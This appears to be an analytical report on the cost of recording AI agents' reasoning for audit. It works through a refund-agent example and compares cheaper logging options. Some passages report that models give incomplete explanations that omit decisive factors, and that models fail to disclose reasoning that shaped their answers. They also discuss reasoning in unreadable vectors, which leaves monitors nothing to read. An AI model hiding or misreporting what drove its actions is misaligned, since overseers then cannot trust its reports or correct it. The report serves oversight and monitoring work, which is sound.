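Token counts are also hard to compare across providers. The median question took about 75,000 tokens with Claude, 28,000 with OpenAI's model and 9,000 with Google's. Kim and Huang attribute this to differences in how providers report reasoning tokens, but reasoning added at most a fifth to the totals, so it can hardly explain an eightfold gap. The models may have made different numbers of calls, or the software may have counted the repeated input differently. Comparing one provider's model at two settings is more reliable.

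The delay varied widely between models even on the same questions:

| Model | Median time with less reasoning | Median time with more | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 9.9 seconds | 31.2 seconds | 9.0 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.6 seconds | 25.0 seconds | 4.2 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.2 seconds | 25.5 seconds | 2.8 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36.9 seconds | 44.5 seconds | 4.0 points |

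GPT-5.2 took 3.2 times as long at the higher setting as at the lower one, and the other models took 1.2 to 1.3 times as long. GPT-5.2 also gained the most accuracy, apparently because it had explored the database too little at the lower setting.

Differences between tasks explain much of the remaining disagreement. Wani and colleagues' median of 94.7% comes from test questions that a model answers in one response. The prompts and answers are short, so reasoning is nearly the whole cost. An agent also rereads a long history and writes commands, code and file contents. In Yuan and colleagues' runs, reasoning made up 45.8% to 67.6% of the output of Gemma, Google's open-weight model, and 29.0% to 40.7% of Qwen's. Tool calls made up much of the rest.

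Combining these shares with Smékal's gives a rough estimate for a long agent run. If output is about half the spending and reasoning is 29% to 68% of output, writing the reasoning accounts for roughly 15% to 35% of the spending. The figures come from different models and tasks, and the estimate omits the cost of rereading the reasoning. Still, a retailer would greatly overestimate its agent's reasoning costs if it applied the 94.7% from single questions.

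### Steps that reasoning saves

Reasoning can also reduce costs by preventing failed steps. Suppose an ordinary agent step reads 40,000 cached tokens and 1,000 new ones, and writes 300. At the example prices, that step costs 2.6 cents. Twenty short reasons would then cover their cost if they prevented a little over three such steps, while twenty long ones would have to prevent about 31.

Yuan and colleagues observed a larger saving. On ADE-Bench, a set of data-analysis tasks, Gemma took an average of 18.0 turns with reasoning and 108.8 without. Without reasoning, it often got stuck repeating file edits that failed. Of its 2,757 attempts to edit files, 95.4% failed, and one run lasted 786 turns. A few such runs raise the average a great deal, and a simple limit on repeated failures might have stopped them more cheaply. Qwen also usually needed fewer turns with reasoning, but the difference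 was much smaller.

In other results, more reasoning raised the total cost. Smékal's agent attempted the same five coding tasks at three levels of reasoning effort, and the typical cost of a run rose from $0.117 at the lowest level to $0.561 at the highest, even counting any steps that the reasoning saved. The agent solved four of the tasks at least 98% of the time, so more reasoning could do little to improve its success rate.

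More reasoning can even lead to more wasted steps. *ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 28 tools with meaningless names, so they had to learn what each one did by trying it. In one version, seven of the names changed places between tasks. An agent that had kept a list of which name ran which tool could have found a moved tool with at most six extra calls. If a name now ran a different tool, the agent could try that tool's old name next, and repeat this until it reached the tool it needed.

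The agents rarely worked this out. Gemini 3.1 Pro needed an average of 80.8 actions to complete five tasks when the names stayed the same and 152.4 when they changed. The shortcut would have added about 17 actions over the four changes if the agent had identified every tool during the first task, but it hadn't. Toh and colleagues report that agents completed more tasks at higher reasoning settings, but they did so by searching more exhaustively and used significantly more tokens.

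Paying for the highest effort setting doesn't guarantee better results. Wani and colleagues found that DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy on a set of hard science questions fell by 1.7 percentage points when its effort setting went from high to maximum.

An operator should therefore compare the cost of completed tasks, not individual calls. An agent that reasons less may cost more overall if it fails more often and someone has to repeat or correct its work, though the clearest evidence for this comes from only one model that kept failing at one kind of edit.

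All of these studies are about native reasoning, so it is unclear whether short reasons in a reason field save enough steps to offset the tokens, money and time they use.

### What the record alone adds

Many agents would reason even if nobody kept a log, because reasoning helps them complete their tasks. The tokens, money and time used for that reasoning are part of getting the task done. Accountability adds only what the operator would save by dropping the log and changing nothing else.

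| Situation | What the log adds | Extra cost per run of 20 calls | Extra cost per million runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent already reasons, and the retailer stores the text or summary it receives | Storage | Less than 0.1 cent | Less than $1,000 |
| The retailer also has the agent write a short reason for each call | 150 tokens per call | 8.2 cents | $82,000 |
| The retailer turns on native reasoning only to have something to log | 1,500 tokens per call | 82 cents | $817,000 |

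Storing what the agent already writes is by far the cheapest option, but its value depends on what the provider returns. For 8.2 cents a run, the retailer gets a fully readable reason for each call. Native reasoning is hard to justify for the log alone. If it also makes the agent more accurate, the retailer should weigh most of its cost against the refunds the agent gets right.

The formula leaves out the small cost of including the reason field's description in every prompt. If ten tools each have a 50-token description of the field, that adds 500 tokens to every prompt, or about 0.6 cents over 20 calls.

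The ordinary steps in the example cost 2.6 cents each, so a run of 20 costs 52 cents, and the short reasons add about 16%. The true increase may be higher or lower, because an agent that has to state its reasons may also make more or fewer calls, or write less native reasoning. The retailer can measure the increase by running the same tasks with and without the reasons. Smékal found that even identical runs varied in cost, typically by a factor of about 1.34 in either direction. By a standard statistical calculation, the retailer would therefore need a little over 60 runs of the same task with the reasons, and as many without, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 16% increase. With only five runs of each, the measured increase could easily be zero or twice the true figure.

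## How can the cost be cut, and what does each saving take out of the record?

Twenty short reasons cost 8.2 cents in the example run. An operator can pay less by having the agent give reasons less often, write fewer words, or choose its actions without writing anything. Some of these savings remove little from the record, while others leave no reasons in it.

### Reasons only for consequential calls

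An operator can require a reason only before consequential actions. It should decide in advance which tools these are, because an agent that chooses for itself may skip the call that matters most. A workable rule is to require a reason if a call

- changes stored data or moves money,
- sends information to a third party, even in a web search,
- opens especially sensitive data, such as health or bank records, or
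- closes a case.

The last condition covers refusals because an agent that turns a customer down makes no payment, so a log with reasons only for payments would omit the reason for the refusal. Some tools, such as a terminal, can do almost anything. A terminal command may list files or delete them, so the software should require a reason unless the command is on a list of harmless ones.

Suppose that in the 20-call run, the 12th call pays a refund, the 16th files a claim with the courier and the 19th closes the case. The last call produces the message to the customer, and the others only look things up. If the agent writes a 150-token reason before only the 12th, 16th and 19th calls, the three reasons cost 0.90 cents to write, 0.18 cents to read as new input and 0.06 cents to reread from the cache. The total is 1.14 cents, 86% less than the 8.2 cents for twenty reasons. For 8.2 cents, the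 agent could write about 1,000 tokens before each of the three calls.

The log no longer includes the agent's reasons for lookups. Those reasons are usually obvious, but if the agent opened the wrong customer's file, the action log would show an investigator the mistake but not why the agent made it.

Developers can easily add a reason field to only the tools that need one. Switching native reasoning on for individual calls is harder. Anthropic's *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* warns that changing the thinking or effort settings during a conversation breaks the cache, although Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 allow effort changes without breaking it. At the example prices, losing the cache even once can cost more than the twenty short reasons.

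### Short reasons in fixed fields

The agent can also write less each time. For the lamp, its reason could consist of three fields:

```json
{
  "evidence": ["order_7731.delivered", "file_7731.damage_report"],
  "rule": "refunds.damaged_goods",
  "decision": "refund_full"
}
```

This takes about 50 tokens, a third of the length of a short reason in free text. It would cost 2.7 cents for all twenty calls and 0.4 cents for the three consequential ones. Software can also check most of it before the payment goes through:

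| Field | What software can check |
|---|---|
| Evidence | Both records exist, concern order 7731, and appear in the action log before the refund |
| Rule | The rule was in force on 14 May, and the cited records meet its conditions |
| Decision | The call refunds the full $84 |

But the form has no place for store credit, doubts or the customer's threat. An agent that paid because of the threat could fill in the same three fields, whereas in free text it might have mentioned the threat. A fourth field for other considerations would recover some of this information, if the agent used it.

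Shorter reasoning need not make the agent's decisions worse. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) compared reasoning that followed the same plan at different lengths. For reasoning models, length made almost no difference to accuracy on 500 mathematics problems. Cutting reasoning steps is riskier. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) penalised a small 2024 model for length during training. The model's average response to school mathematics problems shrank from 78 to 29 tokens, and its accuracy fell from 53.9% to 35.6%. If the refund agent has no native reasoning, the three fields give it no room to count the 41 days, so a tool should do the counting.

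A model can also condense its own longer reasoning. *Accordion-Thinking* (2026) trained a model to write a structured summary of each reasoning step. Two people checked 20 of these summaries and found that one left out critical information. The sample is small, so the true share of summaries with such omissions could be anywhere from almost none to a quarter.

### Lower effort

Many providers offer an effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons and, in an agent, how much it does. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, compared the cost of different settings on tasks that a model had solved at all of them. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, GPT-5.6 Sol's average cost rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at extra high. The model reasoned more in each call, and the number of calls rose from 14.7 to 28.4.

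Higher effort did not always help. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, Sol solved five tasks at extra high effort that it had failed at high effort, but failed eight that it had solved at high effort. Each task ran only once per setting, so chance may explain much of the difference.

Turning reasoning off can raise the total cost. GPT-5.6 Luna made an average of 21.5 calls without reasoning and 5.4 at low effort on tasks it solved at every setting. The runs without reasoning cost 4.58 times as much.

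Sun, Kwon and colleagues recommend starting at the lowest effort and moving to the highest only after a failed check. This matched or beat the success rate of always using the highest setting, and cost less for most of the commercial models. A retailer can't wait to see whether a refund was a mistake, so its check must come before the payment. It could use the checks on the three fields and have the agent decide again at higher effort if one fails. The log should keep both attempts.

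A lower effort setting can also shorten the reasons the operator asked for. According to Anthropic, the setting affects all of Claude's output, including explanations and tool-call arguments, and a reason field is one such argument. *Anthropic Effort Parameter*, a documentation page for LiteLLM, which connects software to many models, adds that Claude tends to go straight to action at lower settings.

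### Letting the model decide when to reason

Some models, such as Claude, decide whether to reason. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* explains that when Claude skips reasoning, the response has no thinking block. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 on questions with a fixed choice of answers. The model didn't reason at all at the two lowest effort settings, and at the highest it reasoned on only about a fifth of the questions. A refund decision might prompt more reasoning, but an operator can't count on it.

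An entry can be empty even when the model has reasoned. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) tested OpenAI models on human rights cases with three prompts. The reasoning summary was empty in 50%, 20% and 7% of calls, although the models used thousands of reasoning tokens. The operator should therefore store the reasoning token count with each entry, to show whether an empty summary means that the model didn't reason (a count of zero) or that the provider returned nothing readable (a high count).

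Developers can also train a model to reason selectively. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Think?*, observed that reasoning from one step often supports the agent's next few actions too. They took completed runs, removed one passage of reasoning at a time, and measured how much less likely the model became to take the same actions:

dⱼ = ℓⱼ(with the passage) − ℓⱼ(without it)

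Here ℓⱼ is the average log-probability of the tokens in action j. If removing a passage lowers a typical token's probability from 0.9 to 0.8, d is about 0.12. They removed a passage only if d stayed below a threshold for the current action and every later one. They then trained Qwen3.5-9B on the shortened runs and applied the same test during reinforcement learning. Compared with ordinary training, this cut reasoning tokens by 32% to 80% on four sets of tasks, with similar success rates.

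This test keeps the passages that made the model's actions more likely, so they may be better evidence than the average log entry. But the test doesn't measure an action's consequences. If the refund follows predictably from earlier reasoning, the agent may pay it without recording a new reason, and the investigator has to search several steps back for the original one.

Other approaches have the same weakness. *Ada-RS* (2026) trains a shopping agent to write little or no reasoning for easy requests, and AWS's *Reasoning and execution cost optimization* advises using tokens in proportion to a decision's complexity. A $5,000 refund may be easy to decide but still consequential, so these methods could leave little or no reasoning for it in the record. This also makes Wei and colleagues' complexity score a poor trigger for reason fields. An operator that uses a model trained to reason less on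 easy requests should still require a reason for every consequential call.

*Switch-Reasoner* (2026) makes thinking a tool call, so an action log would show when the model chose to reason and when it didn't.

### Does shorter reasoning tell a reader less?

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* (2025) reports that models that think for longer tend to be easier to monitor. It also reports that a smaller model at high effort could match the capability of a larger one at low effort while being easier to monitor. The smaller model needed more computation, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". The operator may not pay more, though. If the smaller model writes five times as many tokens, its output costs less if its price per token is below a fifth of the larger model's.

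*Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) measured how far each feature of a case was enough on its own to produce GPT-5.4's decision, then counted the explanations that omitted a more decisive feature.

| Reasoning effort | Recommending an advisor | Monitoring prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 25% |
| Low | 60% | 12% |
| Medium | 48% | 9% |
| High | 40% | 3% |

More reasoning was clearly associated with fewer omissions, but even at high effort, two in five explanations of the advisor recommendations left out a more decisive feature, much as the refund agent might leave out the threat.

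These results concern settings that an operator can change. Providers can also train a model to reason in fewer words, and this has more mixed effects. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, trained three small models with three methods. They measured faithfulness by how much a model's reasoning in one case helped other models predict its answer in a similar case:

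gain = (accuracy with the reasoning − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

If the reasoning raises prediction accuracy from 60% to 70%, the gain is 0.10 / 0.40, or 25% of the possible improvement. The gain fell in 11 of the 15 settings tested, mainly because the trained models answered less consistently, which no explanation can make up for. In one setting, though, the reasoning became 65% shorter and the gain rose from 29.8% to 33.1%.

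Signs of outside influence survived compression better. A reader could still detect when a model had adapted its answer to a user's known views, even with reasoning up to 70% shorter. Misleading hints in medical questions, such as a remark that most colleagues favour a certain answer, became much harder to detect only under the heaviest compression. At that level, the reader judged that Qwen3-8B's reasoning had ignored the hint in 40% of the responses that adopted the hinted answer, compared with 6% before training. The loss depended more on how far training had shortened a model's reasoning than on its final length.

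Lewis-Lim and colleagues did not test complex agents, but their results suggest that moderately shorter reasoning might still reveal the customer's threat. An operator should still be wary of extreme compression.

### A probe in place of reasoning

An operator with access to a model's activations can use a probe to decide whether the model needs a tool. Sun, Liu and colleagues found that reasoning about this question often suppressed necessary calls. They trained probes on 900 tasks, each labelled by whether the model failed without a tool. Before the model writes anything, the probe estimates the probability that it needs a tool. Software compares this estimate with a threshold and starts the model's response with a fixed sentence, which states either that the model can answer directly or that it needs a tool. The model continues from there and may still do the opposite.

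The probes had an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96. With a threshold of 0.5, six models made 38% fewer tool calls on average, and their accuracy fell by 1.7 percentage points. A prompt that described tools as expensive reduced calls by a similar amount but lowered accuracy by 8.4 points. The probe takes less than a millisecond. In tests with web searches, it avoided up to 56% of the calls with no loss of accuracy.

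The method does not record the agent's reason for calling a tool. The software chooses the opening sentence, which reads like a reason, so a log that attributes it to the agent would be misleading. An operator can store p, the threshold and the version of the probe to explain why the software steered the model towards a tool. For a refund, though, the retailer wants to know whether the agent should have paid, and these values don't show that because paying a refund always requires a tool. The probe is therefore better suited to lookups.

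### Reasoning in vectors instead of words

A model can also reason without producing text. *TAC-CoT* (Do, Bae and colleagues, 2026) replaced each passage of written reasoning with three vectors, which are lists of numbers that the model computes and feeds back into itself. After every three vectors, the model either makes a tool call or gives its answer. Tool calls, results and answers remain ordinary text.

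They measured cost in forward passes, each of which produces one token or vector. For comparison, they trained models on the same examples to reason in words, and both kinds of model could use tools.

| Model | Accuracy on mathematics | Forward passes | Accuracy on factual questions | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 48.4% → 53.9% | 104 → 42 | 42.4% → 45.8% | 283 → 44 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 53.4% → 59.2% | 76 → 35 | 51.1% → 53.1% | 245 → 48 |
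| Qwen3-4B | 68.5% → 74.5% | 110 → 40 | 58.5% → 60.6% | 244 → 42 |

The largest gain on a single test was 8.8 points, and the largest saving was a factor of 6.8. All three models are very small, so it is unclear whether leading models would benefit as much.

An agent that reasons in vectors can leave a complete log of its actions but no written reasoning. The provider can read encrypted reasoning, but nobody can read these vectors directly. During training, Do and colleagues used a separate decoder to reconstruct the written reasoning from the vectors, but they discard the decoder when the model is in use. An operator could keep it for investigations, but someone would first have to test whether the reconstructed text matches what drives the agent's actions.

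### Markers for the agent's current answer

In *Behavior Cue Reasoning*, Cui, Killian and Ammanabrolu (2026) tried to make reasoning cheaper and easier to follow. They trained two small models to insert a marker whenever their best answer changed, followed by the new answer and a second marker for continuing or stopping. The refund agent might then record "refuse", "store credit" and "refund in full" in its reasoning as it came to favour each one. That would preserve the rejected options, which an action log leaves out.

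Software can also use the markers to time an intervention. On competition mathematics, a second model was given only the sequence of answers and the amount of reasoning between them. It learned to stop the reasoning early, which saved up to 50% of the wasted tokens. Wasted tokens are those written after the correct answer appeared or in attempts that never reached it, so the saving as a share of all tokens is smaller.

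The safety test was a game in which an agent has to reach objects without entering forbidden squares too often. Training Qwen3-8B to use the markers left its success rate at 46%. The rate rose to 96% when a program checked the proposed moves against rules and replaced an unsafe final move with the latest safe one from the reasoning. The program found a safe move in over 80% of the cases that would have ended in an unsafe one. Language models used to detect unsafe moves were unreliable with or without the markers.

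A retailer could use this method where software can check each proposed action, but the log must record any replacement. Otherwise the stored reasoning would lead to a different action from the one in the action log. The markers show what the agent favours but not why, so the operator still needs the text between them. The operator also has to train the model, because Cui and colleagues could not produce the behaviour by prompting.

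### Explanations on request

The cheapest approach is to generate an explanation only when someone asks for one. At the example prices, having a model read a 40,000-token history as new input and write a 300-token explanation costs 16.6 cents. If customers question one run in a thousand, the explanations needed for a million runs cost $166 in total, compared with about $82,000 for recording twenty short reasons in every run.

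An explanation written after the refund is a self-report, even if the same model writes it from the complete history, because the model already knows the outcome and perhaps the complaint. Like other self-reports, it may describe what would justify the refund instead of what led to it.

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tested whether models admit that their reasoning influenced their answers. The researchers inserted reasoning that led a model to leave an item out of a list, then asked it why the item was missing. They did this for 30,000 responses and counted an answer as disclosure only if the model gave the inserted reasoning as its reason for the omission. They concluded that models won't disclose the influence.

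Questioning the model later can still produce leads. OpenAI found that asking a model follow-up questions and reading the reasoning behind its replies can make monitoring more effective. The retailer should label these replies as later statements and store them separately from the reasoning log. This approach also depends on the retailer keeping the full history and the provider still offering the same model when a customer complains.

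### The options compared

An operator can combine several of these methods. For the refund agent, recording three fixed fields before each consequential call costs less than half a cent per run and gives an auditor something to check.

| Option | Saving | What remains in the record | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons only for consequential calls | 86% in the example run | Reasons for the actions that matter, but not for lookups | Most agents that pay, delete or send |
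| Three fixed fields | About two-thirds of the tokens per reason | Claims that software can check, without doubts or rejected options | Decisions under written rules |
| Low effort, raised after a failed check | Varies; Sol cost 4.5 times as much at extra high effort as at low | Shorter reasons, some possibly missing | Tasks with a reliable check before the action takes effect |
| Model decides when to reason | 32% to 80% of reasoning tokens for Cheng, Huang and colleagues | Reasons at some steps, regardless of consequence | Long runs, with required reasons for consequential calls |
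| Probe | 38% of tool calls | A score and a threshold, but no reason | Frequent, harmless lookups |
| Reasoning in vectors | Up to 6.8 times fewer forward passes | Tool calls and results only | Low-stakes tasks that the action log can explain |
| Markers for the current answer | Up to 50% of wasted reasoning tokens | The sequence of answers, and the reasoning if the operator keeps it | Operators that can train a model and check actions by rule |
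| Explanation on request | Over 99% if few people ask | The action log and a later self-report | Actions that are cheap to reverse |
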